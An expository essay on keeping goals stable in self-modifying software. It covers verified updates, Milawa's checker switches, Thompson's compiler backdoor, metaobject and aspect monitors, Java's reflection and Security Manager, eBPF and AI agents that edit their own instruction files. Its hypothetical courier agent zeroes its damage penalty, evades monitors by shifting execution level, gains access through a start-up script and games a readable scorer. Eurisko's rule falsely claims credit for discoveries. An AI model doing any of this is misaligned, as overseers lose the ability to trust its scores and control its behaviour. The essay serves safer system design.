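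Sometimes a program's state doesn't contain the information needed to choose a safe moment for an update. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a client gets a security token from one component and passes it to a server, which uses the same component to verify it. The new version of the component uses incompatible encryption, so the system deadlocks if the update happens after the client has received a token and before the server has checked it. In the model, each version of the component has only one state, so mapping the old state to the new one is trivial, but that state doesn't record whether a token is outstanding. An and colleagues therefore generate a monitor that tracks recent events and allows the update only when no token is outstanding.

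### Why no procedure can judge every update

Gupta, Jalote and Barua's *A formal framework for on-line software version change* (1996) gives a general definition of a valid update, under which the updated program must eventually reach a state that the new version could have reached from a normal start. The paper shows that validity is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every update.

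A short argument shows why this is undecidable. For any program $M$, we can write a new version of the courier that begins by reading a flag. At a normal start the flag is 0, and the courier works as usual and never changes it. If the flag is 1, the courier runs $M$, and if $M$ finishes, the courier clears its memory and makes a normal start. An update to this version whose state transformer sets the flag to 1 is valid exactly when $M$ finishes. A procedure that could decide whether any given update is valid could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

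People can still prove many updates valid one at a time, and Gupta and colleagues give sufficient conditions for validity in an ordinary programming language. A more awkward problem is that the definition doesn't match what users want. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from one computer. If a computer is already over the limit and its connections stay open, the server never reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself, so the update is invalid, even though an update that cuts off every user would be valid.

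Hayden and colleagues concluded that no general definition of a correct update was adequate, and that programmers should state the particular properties they care about. For a database, one property is that a value stored before the update can still be read after it, whatever else clients do in between. To check such properties, they merged the old and new versions into a single ordinary program that can switch from the old version to the new at any update point. They proved that the merged program behaves like the original with the update applied, so existing verification tools can check the update by analysing the merged program.

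The researchers tried this on updates between releases of Redis, a widely used database, and on some smaller programs. The tools found mistakes in the state transformers, including some they hadn't planted. Checking an update took about four times as long as checking a single version. For the larger programs, they used a tool that explores many possible runs but may not cover all of them. The method assumes a program that does one thing at a time, and it skips the server's networking code.

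### Milawa's rule for replacing its proof checker

Merging requires both versions to exist already, but a system that rewrites itself repeatedly needs a rule for versions nobody has written yet. The theorem prover Milawa has one. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) describe how Milawa replaces its own proof checker and why the result can be trusted.

Milawa starts with a checker of about 800 lines of Lisp. It accepts a proof only if every step applies one basic rule of inference. For example, one rule leads from $B$ to "$A$ or $B$", where $A$ can be any statement. Proofs written out in such small steps are very long, so Milawa has a command called `switch`, which installs a new checker that can take larger steps. Before the switch, the user must have proved a *fidelity claim* about the new checker:

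$$\text{New}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists p\; \big(\text{Original}(p) \,\wedge\, \text{conclusion}(p) = \text{conclusion}(x)\big)$$

In words, whenever the new checker accepts $x$ as a proof, there is a fully detailed proof $p$ of the same statement that the original checker would accept. (Both checkers must use the same axioms and the same list of earlier theorems.)

Suppose a new checker also lets a proof go from $B$ to "$A_1$ or ($A_2$ or $B$)" in one step. To prove its fidelity claim, we show how to expand this step into two uses of the basic rule. The first derives "$A_2$ or $B$" from $B$, and the second derives "$A_1$ or ($A_2$ or $B$)" from that. By induction on proof size, every proof that uses the new step has an expanded version. The new step saves work because Milawa never has to construct the expanded version.

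When Milawa starts up, it goes through a series of these switches:

| Checker | Larger steps it adds | What checks its fidelity claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | none | no fidelity claim needed |
| 2 | rules for "and", "or" and "not" | checker 1 |
| 3 | facts about basic functions | checker 2 |
| 4–9 | further intermediate steps | the checker before each |
| 10 | rewriting expressions under stated conditions | checker 9 |
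| 11 | whole proof tactics | checker 10 |

Each checker vets its successor for fidelity to the original checker. Every switch therefore has to meet the same standard, and small losses can't add up from one version to the next, as they can when each update may be slightly worse than the one before.

### What Milawa keeps fixed

`switch` replaces only the checker. The rest of Milawa's 1,700-line kernel stays the same, including the loop that processes commands, the records of axioms and theorems, and the test that a new checker must pass. The Lisp system that runs the kernel also stays the same.

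The kernel keeps the logic and the running code consistent. The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, while the computer runs a Lisp program with the same name. Whenever a user defines an ordinary function, the kernel adds matching definitions to the logic and the running code. It also rejects attempts to redefine its own functions, because otherwise a user could prove a fidelity claim about one function and then run another.

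None of this would help if the original checker were faulty. Davis and Myreen therefore used a separate prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that the Lisp system executes the kernel correctly. They wrote that Lisp system, Jitawa, for the purpose. Its 8,200 lines of verified machine code include a just-in-time compiler. Together, these proofs show that Milawa can never prove a false statement, however anyone uses `switch`. That conclusion still relies on HOL4, on the model of the processor, on hardware that works as the model describes, and on 200 lines of unverified C that set aside memory and start the system.

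### Why Löb's theorem doesn't block the switch

The Löbian obstacle arises when a system has to prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, that whatever it can prove is true. Milawa's fidelity claim has a different form:

$$\text{New proves } \varphi \;\rightarrow\; \Box\varphi$$

Here $\Box\varphi$ means that the original checker would accept some proof of $\varphi$. The claim connects one kind of proof to another and leaves open whether $\varphi$ is true. If Milawa's logic were inconsistent, the original checker would accept a proof of every statement, so the claim would hold for any new checker. Proving the claim therefore gives no information about whether the logic is consistent, so the theorems of Gödel and Löb don't prevent such a proof.

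Milawa still relies on its own theorems being true. Once the current checker has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim, the command loop installs the new checker and from then on records as a theorem whatever the new checker accepts. The proof that this is safe was done in HOL4 rather than in Milawa, and it uses a stronger logic that its users have to take on trust. The designers avoided the obstacle by putting the decision to trust a new checker into the fixed core and justifying that decision from outside.

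A Milawa-style system can keep making such switches without running out of levels, but no new checker can prove anything that the original couldn't. New checkers can only be faster or accept shorter proofs. If the courier started with a slow checker that approved only routes on smooth roads, and the editor could install any checker that provably did the same, the vans would stay off the cobbled shortcut through any number of rewrites, provided the map was right, but the courier could never adopt a better definition of a safe route.

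### Behaviour that no source code shows

Proofs about source code assume that the compiler translates the source faithfully. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how badly this assumption can fail. His argument starts from the fact that people usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version translates the next.

Thompson began with a harmless case. In the C language, `\v` stands for a control character whose code is 11. The first compiler to support it needs the number 11 in its source. Once someone has compiled and installed that version, the source can simply state that `\v` means `\v`, because the installed compiler supplies the number. The 11 then survives every recompilation without appearing in the source. (3-Lisp's interpreter treats addition in the same way, by performing an addition one level up.)

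The attack uses the same mechanism:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Add a second change, so that when the compiler compiles *itself*, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this source, install the result, and put the original clean source back.

Anyone who now recompiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler. The back door is stable under self-rewrite, and reading the source won't reveal it. A compiler could do the same to the courier, replacing the 5 in its scorer with a 0. A proof about the scorer's source would remain valid, but the running scorer would ignore damage.

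Proofs about machine code avoid much of this problem. When Myreen ran the verified just-in-time compilers, the C compiler received them as a list of bytes, so it had nothing to translate. But ordinary compilers still produce the small programs that start such systems and the software that runs HOL4.

David A. Wheeler developed a way to test a suspect compiler, called diverse double-compiling, in work published between 2005 and 2009. It needs the compiler's source and a second, independent compiler:

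1. Compile the source with the second compiler. The resulting program will probably differ from the suspect one byte for byte, because the two compilers generate different code. But it should behave as the source prescribes.
2. Use that program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, and was made by compiling that source with a faithful copy, the two files should be identical, because programs that behave the same way translated the same source. A hidden password routine would show up as a difference. The second compiler can have faults, and even back doors, as long as they don't affect this compilation. The test also requires that compiling the same input always gives the same bytes. Wheeler applied it to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, among others. A match shows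 only that the program corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source to check that it is harmless.

### Choosing what to prove

Nobody has to trust the person or program that writes a proof. Milawa's user interface lets users skip proofs and add any axioms they like, which is safe because the kernel checks every finished proof itself. An AI system could also write the proofs, and the checker would reject its mistakes. Verified updates would then take much less work, but the designers would still have to decide which statement to prove.

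All the successful proofs here compare two exact descriptions, such as a toy program and its machine code, or a new checker and the original. When a goal can be described exactly, such proofs are about the best evidence there is that it can survive self-rewrite, since the theorems cover real code and software has checked each step. The courier program's goal could be described exactly as "returns delivered minus five times damaged for every pair of inputs". A proof that "parcels arrive unbroken" would also need a description of how vans, roads and damage reports behave, and would hold only as far as that description was true. Goals that no one can write down exactly are harder still.

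## Endless loops and confused levels in metaobject systems

3-Lisp's endless tower of interpreters was too slow in practice, as Denker, Suen and Ducasse explain in *The Meta in Meta-object Architectures?* (2008), so everyday languages such as Smalltalk and the Common Lisp Object System (CLOS) used metaobjects instead. A metaobject is an object that defines how other objects behave, for example what happens when a program reads one of their fields. A programmer can change that behaviour by supplying a new metaobject, without running an extra interpreter.

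A metaobject protocol is a documented way for programmers to use and change a chosen part of a language's implementation through its metaobjects. According to Banavar and Lindstrom's *The Design of Object-Oriented Meta-Architectures For Programming Languages*, CLOS needed one because it had to be compatible with several older, mutually incompatible Lisp object systems. Its designers therefore defined a family of languages, which programmers could adjust to their needs.

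Metaobjects also create a regress. In Smalltalk, every object belongs to a class, and every class is an object, so it needs a class too. The class `Foo` is an instance of `Foo class`, which is an instance of `Metaclass`, which is an instance of `Metaclass class`. The chain ends in a circle because `Metaclass class` is an instance of `Metaclass`. This circle is harmless because it only records which object describes which, but circles cause trouble when running code follows them.

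The reflective tower protected programs from endless loops and confused levels. Each reflective procedure belongs to one particular interpreter, so work done at level 1 doesn't trigger procedures meant for level 0. Metaobject systems lack this protection. Their metaobject code runs in the same way as the rest of the program and can call the same libraries, and the system doesn't record whether it is doing base-level or meta-level work.

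### A log stored in the object it logs

In *Avoiding Confusion in Metacircularity*, Chiba, Kiczales and Lamping (1996) work through a small CLOS extension that logs every access to an object's fields. Their example class, `point`, has fields `x` and `y`. If a program sets `x` to 3, reads `x` and then sets `y` to 5, the log should list those three events.

CLOS lets programmers write such extensions in ordinary CLOS, so the easiest place to keep the log is a third field in each point, called `history`. The metaobject then changes what it means to read a field. In outline:

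```
read field F of P:
    old := read field "history" of P
    set field "history" of P to old plus "get F"
    return the stored value of F
```

When a program reads `x`, the first line of the procedure reads `history`. But `history` is also a field of this point, so reading it starts the procedure again, which reads `history` again. The program never reaches the second line, so it logs nothing and never returns `x`.

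The usual patch is a special test:

```
read field F of P:
    if F is not "history":
        old := read field "history" of P
        set field "history" of P to old plus "get F"
    return the stored value of F
```

This test ends the loop, and setting a field needs the same test. Chiba and colleagues call the fix ad hoc because such tests can be hard to reason about and don't work in general. The log was also supposed to be hidden, but a program that asks for the fields of `point` still gets `history` as well as `x` and `y`. The extra field will confuse people who use debuggers and browsers, and some may write code that depends on it.

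Chiba and colleagues trace both faults to what they call implementation-level conflation. In the example, users of `point` see logged fields, while plain fields store the data. CLOS represents both kinds of field with a single class and a single object, so every read of a point's field is logged, even a read made by the logging code itself.

They considered two other repairs. One keeps the logs in the class instead of in each point. This fixes both faults, but the programmer has to write a table that matches points to logs, and CLOS can't optimise that table as it does ordinary fields. The other stores the logs beneath the fields, in a cruder kind of storage found in Tiny CLOS, a simplified research version of the language. But programmers then have to learn a second mechanism, and there are only two layers. Building logged fields on database-backed fields, which are themselves built on plain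 ones, requires three.

### Separating an object from its implementation

Chiba and colleagues' own solution, the meta-helix, uses two classes. The class `point` has the logged fields `x` and `y`, and the class `point*` has the plain fields `history`, `x` and `y`. Each point holds only a tag that marks it as a point and a reference to the `point*` object that implements it.

To read `x`, the metaobject follows the reference, updates `history` in the `point*` object and reads `x` there. These are plain reads and writes, so they don't trigger logging. A program that lists the fields of `point` gets only `x` and `y`. Programmers can stack as many of these layers as they need and use ordinary CLOS in each one. The name comes from the way each layer leads down to a nearly identical one, like a spiral staircase, whereas plain CLOS would lead back to the same layer.

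The separation is easy to lose. A programmer might make `point` a subclass of `point*` because the two are so similar, but `point` would then inherit the `history` field. Chiba and colleagues note that the meta-helix removes only the circularities that the architecture itself introduces, so a programmer can still create one by implementing logged fields in terms of logged fields.

### A beep that freezes the system

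In the CLOS example, a careful reader can find the loop in the extension's own code. Denker and colleagues describe a loop that passes through a library. They were working in Squeak, a version of Smalltalk, with a tool that attaches a *link* to any part of a method. When the program reaches that part, the link calls a metaobject. They attached a link to the method that adds an item to an ordered collection, so that the computer would beep whenever the method ran. Programmers sometimes do this to hear whether a piece of code is in use. The system froze as soon as they installed the link.

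They then replaced the ordinary beep with one that calls Squeak's virtual machine directly. This worked, and the computer beeped even when they typed in the editor. The fault therefore had to be in the code that the ordinary beep runs, not in the linking tool. Squeak's sound code adds each new sound to an ordered collection, so every beep set off another beep before it could finish.

One could give the metaobjects their own copies of the system's libraries, but the copies would take up space and go out of date, and in a language like Smalltalk it's hard to work out which methods to copy. Special tests would clutter the code and treat only the symptom. Denker and colleagues instead restored the information that the tower had provided. Each thread gets a *meta-context*, an object that stores the current level as a number, starting at 0. Each link can have a level at which it is active. With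 the beep link set to level 0, the following happens:

1. Ordinary code adds an item to a collection. The current level is 0, so the link is active.
2. The link raises the level to 1 and calls the beep.
3. The sound code adds a sound to a collection and reaches the same link. The level is now 1, so the link does nothing and the sound code carries on.
4. The beep finishes and the level returns to 0. This happens even if the beep ends in an error.

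A thread started during meta-level work inherits its parent's level, so it can't restart the loop. Because the level is a number, the contexts form their own tower, in which unused levels add no overhead. A link set to level 1 is active only while level-1 code is running, and it raises the level to 2.

The code that changes the level would normally call library methods that might have links attached, so Denker and colleagues copied every method it uses and edited the copies to call only each other. Copying methods was a bad solution for the whole system, but it was workable for this small, fixed core.

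They also measured the time for 100,000 metaobject calls:

| What the metaobject does | Without levels | With levels | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 ms | 614 ms | 1,706% |
| Beeps | 942 ms | 1,543 ms | 64% |
| Calls 1,000 empty methods | 8,029 ms | 8,543 ms | 6.4% |

The percentages vary a lot, but each call takes about 5 or 6 microseconds longer in all three rows. How much this slows a whole program depends on how often it calls metaobjects.

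The meta-context solves only half of the CLOS problem, since it stops the loop but doesn't hide an added field. Denker and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-helix is more general in this respect. But the meta-helix doesn't record which level is running, so the programmer has to call the right version of each object explicitly.

The tool, Reflectivity, is now part of the standard distribution of Pharo, another Smalltalk system. Costiou, Aranega and Denker (2020), in *Looking back on 10 years of use*, report that Pharo's breakpoints depend on it. Programmers used to insert a halt instruction in the source code, which caused endless recursion if the halting code called the method that contained the instruction. The new breakpoints are links that don't trigger themselves.

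### Making separate levels the default

Aspect-oriented languages have the same problem. In AspectJ, an extension of Java, an aspect is code that runs whenever the program reaches a step that meets a given condition. In *Execution Levels for Aspect-Oriented Programming*, Tanter, Figueroa and Tabareau give the example of an aspect that prints a point whenever one of the point's methods runs. Printing a point runs one of its methods, so the aspect triggers itself.

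AspectJ programmers often add a check that ignores everything that happens while the aspect's code is running. Tanter and colleagues show several ways in which this goes wrong:

- An aspect can wrap a method, so that the method runs as part of the aspect's code. If the method `move` calls `setX`, the check hides the call to `setX`, and the log shows only `move`.
- Each aspect's check covers only its own activity. If a second aspect counts how often the program uses each point, its count includes uses by the first aspect.
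- If the aspect leaves the printing to a separate thread, the check no longer recognises it as the aspect's work, and the loop returns.

A faulty monitor can also change the program's results. In another of their examples, a logging aspect raises an error because its log has no name. An error handler meant for missing data in a drawing operation catches this error, and the program returns the shape unchanged, even though nothing was wrong with the drawing operation.

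One remedy borrowed from logic. Forster and Steimann (2006), in *AOP and the antinomy of the liar*, compared aspects that apply to themselves with logical paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". They proposed dividing the language into levels, as Bertrand Russell and Alfred Tarski had done. In *Avoiding infinite recursion with stratified aspects* (2006), Bodden, Forster and Steimann built a compiler that gives each aspect a level and lets it respond only to events from lower levels. But Tanter and colleagues point out that because these levels belong to the program text, events in a shared library at level 0 still count as level 0 when an aspect calls the library, so the aspect can trigger itself again.

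Execution levels belong to the running computation instead. Ordinary code runs at level 0. An aspect that watches it runs at level 1, as does any library code that the aspect calls, so the aspect can't respond to its own activity. When a wrapping aspect lets the original method continue, the level drops back to 0, and `setX` appears in the log. All this happens by default, but programmers can explicitly move a computation up or down a level.

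Tanter and colleagues prove that if a program never shifts levels explicitly, none of its aspects can trigger itself through its own activity. Such a program can still loop forever. In an earlier paper with the same title, Tanter had written that the default avoids endless regression "in all cases", but the later paper gives a counterexample. A function calls itself with `false` when it receives `true`, and stops when it receives `false`. An aspect changes the argument to `true` on every call, so the function never stops. The function itself makes the repeated calls, at level 0, where the aspect is supposed to respond to them. Writing the proof also exposed a mistake in the original rules for levels, which testing had missed because the examples used only two levels.

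The problem is fairly common. Tanter and colleagues read 23 AspectJ projects and found checks against such loops in 10 of them, in 68 of the 496 aspects. They judged from reading the code that all 496 would work under the new default with the checks removed. In early benchmarks, an AspectJ implementation with execution levels was only 2 to 7% slower than the original.

### Monitors built from the parts they monitor

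In each of these cases, someone built a monitor out of parts that it also monitored. The log was stored in a logged field, the beep used the collection method it was meant to announce, and the aspect printed points by calling one of the methods it was tracing. If nothing interrupts the loop, the program hangs, which is at least easy to notice. If a check interrupts it, the program runs, but the monitor may include its own activity or miss some of the program's.

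False observations matter more when another part of the system acts on them. Suppose a monitor counts the courier's delivered parcels by counting new rows in a table. Someone then adds a backup aspect that copies each new row into the same table, with the usual check against copying its own copies. On the day with 40 deliveries and 4 damaged parcels, the monitor counts 80 rows, and the score is $80 - 5 \times 4 = 60$ instead of 20. Nobody has changed the scorer, and the monitor and the backup both work correctly on their own. With execution levels, the backup would write its copies at level 1, and a monitor set to watch level 0 would count 40.

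The published cases are good evidence about what causes such failures, because the programs are short and we can trace each loop in the code. They provide no evidence about whether a system keeps its goal, since none of the programs had one. If the courier's editor deleted the damage penalty, a monitor with perfectly separated levels would accurately record the courier's new behaviour but would not prevent it.

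### Watching the monitor

When a monitor is turned off during meta-level work, a link at the next level can still watch the monitor's own code, so the safeguard itself doesn't go unchecked. Denker and colleagues demonstrate this by attaching a second link to the same collection method, active only at level 1, and having it record which code called the method. For every beep, it recorded a method in the sound system that adds the new sound to a list of active sounds. This was the call that had caused the original freeze. Tanter and colleagues similarly describe using one copy of a tool that looks for conflicts between threads to check a program, and a second copy, one level up, to check the first.

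This works for any particular monitor, but the highest one and the small core that keeps track of the levels always run unwatched. Programmers have to trust both for other reasons, such as having read the code carefully.

Changing a method in Pharo also removes the links attached to it, which is a problem for programs that rewrite themselves. Costiou and colleagues explain that links belong to the method's syntax tree, the structured form of its code, which Pharo rebuilds after every edit. Pharo can't generally work out where the old links belong in the new tree. The courier's editor could therefore accidentally remove a damage monitor while making an unrelated improvement to the monitored method. Pharo can now reinstall links on every access to a named variable, which helps when monitoring a variable that keeps its name. Links also take effect only the next time a method starts, so they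 can't monitor an endless loop that is already running.

A program could also avoid a monitor by changing the level it runs at. In Denker and colleagues' design, any code can call the method that runs code one level higher. If the courier's worker used this method to plan routes, a monitor set to level 0 would record none of the planning. A link with no level set would still be active, but it could trigger itself, as the original beep did.

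## Limits on meta-level access in deployed software

In Denker and colleagues' design, any code could raise its own level. That is acceptable when the people running a system trust all the code in it. But Java was installed on millions of machines, many of which ran code from strangers. Since 2017 its developers have been gradually withdrawing reflective access they once gave to every program.

### Asking a mirror instead of the object

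In most object-oriented languages, a program gets information about an object by calling the object's own methods. `myCar.numberOfDoors()` returns a fact about a car, and `myCar.getClass()` returns an object that represents the car's class, through which the program can reach the class's methods and fields. Every object has a `getClass` method, so any code that can use an object can also reflect on it.

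Bracha and Ungar (2004), in *Mirrors*, argued for taking such methods out of ordinary objects. A program would instead call `Reflection.reflect(myCar)` and receive a mirror, a separate object through which it can inspect the car and, in some languages, change it. If the designers withhold `Reflection` from a piece of code, that code can still use the car but has no way to examine how it works. Mirrors first appeared in a language called Self, and Bracha and Ungar drew three design principles from them:

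- *Encapsulation*: tools should not depend on one particular implementation of reflection. Java's ordinary reflection works only on the running program, so a tool for browsing classes needs a second version to browse classes on another machine. Java's debugging interface uses mirrors and can handle both.
- *Stratification*: reflection should be separate from the base level. If a program never refers to the entry point, developers can safely leave reflection out. They can also add or remove it while the program runs, which Bracha and Ungar consider useful for security.
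- *Ontological correspondence*: mirrors should match the language they describe, and should keep a program's code distinct from its running state. Each language also needs its own mirrors, because a tool that works on the layer below can break rules that the language guarantees.

Stratification is the principle most relevant to keeping goals stable. Klein, a virtual machine for Self that Ungar was developing, had no reflective interface of its own. Programmers debugged it from a separate process, using mirrors that communicated with it over a network. Execution levels track what code does with its reflective access, whereas Klein's programs had no such access.

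In Strongtalk, a version of Smalltalk with mirrors, a programmer edited copies of the relevant parts, and the system then installed all of them in a single step. Suppose the courier's editor reverses the order of the two numbers in the log and updates the scorer to match. If it installed these changes one at a time, a score computed between the two installations would count deliveries as damage.

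Mirrors have some disadvantages. Randall Smith, who helped design Self, observed that it is sometimes unclear whether a method should take an object or its mirror. Mirrors also don't restrict what code can do once it has them, since basic reflection ignores the privacy of other objects. Someone still has to decide to withhold access, although the design makes that easy.

### Private fields that any library could change

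Java's designers meant reflection to support debugging, according to *through looking glass darkly* (2010), but many libraries came to rely on it for other purposes. Several proposals (JEPs) from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, explain what went wrong.

Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), in *JEP draft*, describe a counter that starts at 0 and has methods that only add or subtract 2. Its value is in a private field, which only code in the same class is supposed to touch. A programmer should therefore be able to show that the counter is always even by reading only that class. But "deep reflection" lets code elsewhere turn off the check on a private field and store any number in it. To be sure the counter is even, the programmer would have to examine every library in the program.

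Access to private fields can cause errors even when no one intends harm. Some libraries save objects to a file and later restore them by writing directly to those fields. If the file contains an odd number, the counter becomes odd. If the courier kept its damage penalty in a private field, a library that restored old settings could replace the 5 with a 0, and the scorer's class would still look correct.

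Java also has final fields, which a program should be able to set only once. In JDK 5, released in 2004, the developers let deep reflection change these too, so that outside libraries could restore saved objects. Pressler and Buckley (2025), in *JEP 500*, call this "a poor choice" in retrospect. Relatively little code changes final fields, but any code could, so the virtual machine that runs Java programs can't assume their values stay fixed. For instance, it can't compute an expression containing a final field and then reuse the result. Allowing these changes therefore made all programs harder to reason about and potentially slower.

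The developers restricted deep reflection in stages:

| Release | What changed |
|---|---|
| JDK 9 (2017) | Blocks access to new internal parts of Java. Older parts stay open by default, with a warning on first use. |
| JDK 16 (March 2021) | Blocks the older parts by default, but users can reopen them all with one option. |
| JDK 17 (2021) | Removes that option. Users can still open particular packages, and a few critical internals stay available. |
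| JDK 26 (2026) | Warns when code changes a final field. A later release will refuse by default. |

*JEP 403* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2021) gives two reasons for closing off Java's internals. Some contained cryptographic keys or could perform privileged operations, and outside code that depended on internals made Java harder to maintain. The process was slow because a faster change would have broken working programs. Some library maintainers told their users they could safely ignore the warnings. Protecting final fields will take longer still, and *JEP 500* (Buckley, 2026), a set of slides, describes the current change as the first of three proposals.

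Under the new policy, called integrity by default, only the developer of the whole application (or whoever deploys it) can grant unsafe access, usually with options set when Java starts. A library can't grant itself this access, and including a library doesn't count as consent, because the developer may not know what the library does or even that it is there. In the courier, only the designers could grant this access; the editor, like a library, could not.

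The policy does not protect code files on disk, which matters a great deal for self-rewrite. Pressler and colleagues point out that a Java program can alter such a file before Java loads it, and they leave it to the operating system to prevent this. An editor that could write to the courier's start-up script could give itself access at the next restart.

### A guard inside the program it guarded

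Java's other safeguard, the Security Manager, controlled what code could do to the rest of the machine. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) traces it to Java 1.0, when web browsers downloaded and ran small programs called applets. Before opening a file or a network connection, Java's libraries called the Security Manager, which blocked applets and allowed local code. Java 1.2 replaced this division with the principle of least privilege. All code started with no permissions, and users granted specific permissions to specific code.

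The Security Manager allowed an operation only if all the code that had led up to it had permission. Suppose the courier's worker calls a map library, which opens a file. Both the library and the worker need permission to read that file, even if the worker never reads files itself. The library's developer could limit the check to the library's permissions, but doing this safely took more effort than most developers wanted to put in.

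Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486* that few applications enabled Java's Security Manager, and most of those granted every permission to all code, which defeated its purpose. More than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries still had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to assert permissions of their own, including one that returns the local time, because it reads a file of time zones.

The checks were also slow, so the Security Manager was off by default in Java. It could do nothing about 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. Many attacks exploit trusted code by feeding it malicious data, and checks for untrusted code are poorly suited to stopping them.

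The Security Manager was also weak because it ran inside the same virtual machine as the code it confined. In late 2014 a group of researchers studied attacks that disabled it. Maass (2015), in *Further Defenses for the Security Manager*, calls a manager "defenseless" if its policy grants any permission that would let code change the manager or the policy, and "self-protecting" otherwise. The group found that two extra rules for self-protecting managers stopped the known attacks without breaking ordinary programs. The first barred applications from changing the manager or its policy. The second, with some exceptions, barred classes from loading classes more privileged than themselves. However, the group's tool could enforce the first rule only with Java's just-in-time compiler switched off, which made applets drastically slower. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Study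 of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, examined 87 public exploits and noted that many versions of Java had serious vulnerabilities, some of which let intruders escape the sandbox.

OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in JDK 24, released in 2025, without offering a replacement inside Java. Its developers instead recommend containers, virtual machines and operating system restrictions, which confine the whole program from outside.

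These outside barriers are less precise. Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021) distinguishes a simple sandbox, which blocks an operation however the program reaches it, from a path-dependent one such as the Security Manager, which also checks which code made the request. A container can't let the map library read a file while forbidding the worker to read it. But a simple sandbox is much easier to set up correctly, and an operating system's sandbox also covers code written in other languages. According to the post, the Security Manager's flexibility made it ineffective because developers misused or avoided it.

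Most of this history comes from the people who maintained the Security Manager and wanted to remove it. Their claim that few people used it is still convincing, because developers hardly discussed the warnings that began in JDK 17 and several well-known projects dropped support for it. The evidence that a sandbox inside Java could never have worked is weaker, since Elasticsearch, a search engine, shipped with a policy limiting its own operations.

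Java's separation of levels failed mainly because every library had deep access by default and the Security Manager was exposed to the code it was guarding. Most of the libraries that reached into private fields did so for useful purposes. A program that could gain from changing its own scorer would presumably use such access more harmfully.

### Checking a program before it runs

Linux is stricter with eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. People use it to filter network traffic and measure performance, among other things. The kernel won't load an eBPF program until a component called the verifier has checked it. According to the kernel's documentation, the verifier first checks the program's structure, then simulates every path the program could take and tracks what each register (a small storage slot) might contain.

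Suppose a program uses a number from a network packet to choose an entry from a table of 16, numbered 0 to 15. The number could be anything, so the verifier rejects the program. If the program reads the table only when the number is below 16, the verifier can determine that the number must be between 0 and 15 for any read, so it accepts the read.

A loaded eBPF program can't rewrite its own instructions. Changing it requires loading a new version, which the verifier checks from the beginning. The verifier rejects any program it can't show to be safe, and the program has no legitimate way to alter the verifier. But the verifier is complicated, and researchers have found errors in it that let unsafe programs through. Many versions of Linux therefore allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs.

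This checking greatly limits what an eBPF program can do. As with software updates, no procedure can correctly judge every program, so the verifier rejects some safe ones. A program has only 512 bytes of working memory on its stack and can call only functions the kernel makes available. The verifier at first rejected all loops, but since 2019 it has accepted those it can follow to the end within a fixed limit. The courier's scorer would fit easily within these restrictions, but a route planner that searches for hours would not.

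The verifier also checks only that a program is safe to run, so it would accept a scorer whether its damage penalty was 0 or 5. To protect the courier's goal, the designers would need a checker that rejects any scorer whose results differ from the original's.

### Agents that can write their own instructions

Many AI agents released in 2025 and 2026 keep part of their instructions in ordinary text files. Unlike research agents that rewrite their own code, these products may change only the text that a language model reads. That text can still determine what the agent tries to do.

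Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project's instructions from the file CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's documentation also describes a folder where the agent keeps notes for later sessions, and skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. The agent can edit all of these if it has write permission, but its edits can't override managed settings, which an administrator installs in a system folder and which take priority over user and project settings.

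OpenAI's Codex reads similar instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. OpenAI's documentation describes a sandbox in which Codex can edit the project's files, including AGENTS.md, but can read and not change the folders that contain the project's Codex configuration and version history. The operating system enforces these limits, providing the kind of outside barrier that OpenJDK's developers recommend.

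OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, gives the agent more freedom to modify itself. It keeps a description of the assistant's character in a file called SOUL.md. The standard template contains an invitation for the assistant to revise this file and a request to tell the user when it does. Because the request is in the same file, the assistant could delete it in a revision.

The protected settings mostly control what an agent may do, such as which commands it can run, not what it is trying to achieve. If the courier were such an agent, and its instruction file told it to subtract 5 points for each damaged parcel, it could change the 5 to a 0 without touching a protected setting. To prevent this, the designers could run the scorer on a separate machine that the agent can't log in to. Managed settings don't protect against an agent with an administrator's password, because it could edit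 them like any other file.

Making a scorer read-only prevents the agent from editing it but doesn't hide how it works. An agent that can read its scorer can look for ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted.

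## Early learning programs that rewrote their own rules

From 1976 to the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, worked on Eurisko, a program that learned partly by rewriting its own rules. Its counterparts to the courier's three parts were rules that did the work, rules that could edit other rules, and a numerical score called Worth. The rules could change almost anything in the program, including the records behind the scores. One rule reached the top of the ratings by putting its name on discoveries it hadn't made.

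### Why AM needed new rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM explored elementary mathematics without being set a problem (Lenat 1976, *AM*). It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to one heuristic, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, and repeatedly carried out the one with the best reasons. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way.

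The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts among AM's new ones then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Its heuristics were about sets, and it was now working on numbers. Lenat responded by making heuristics another subject for the program to explore, so that it could use its rules to improve its rules.

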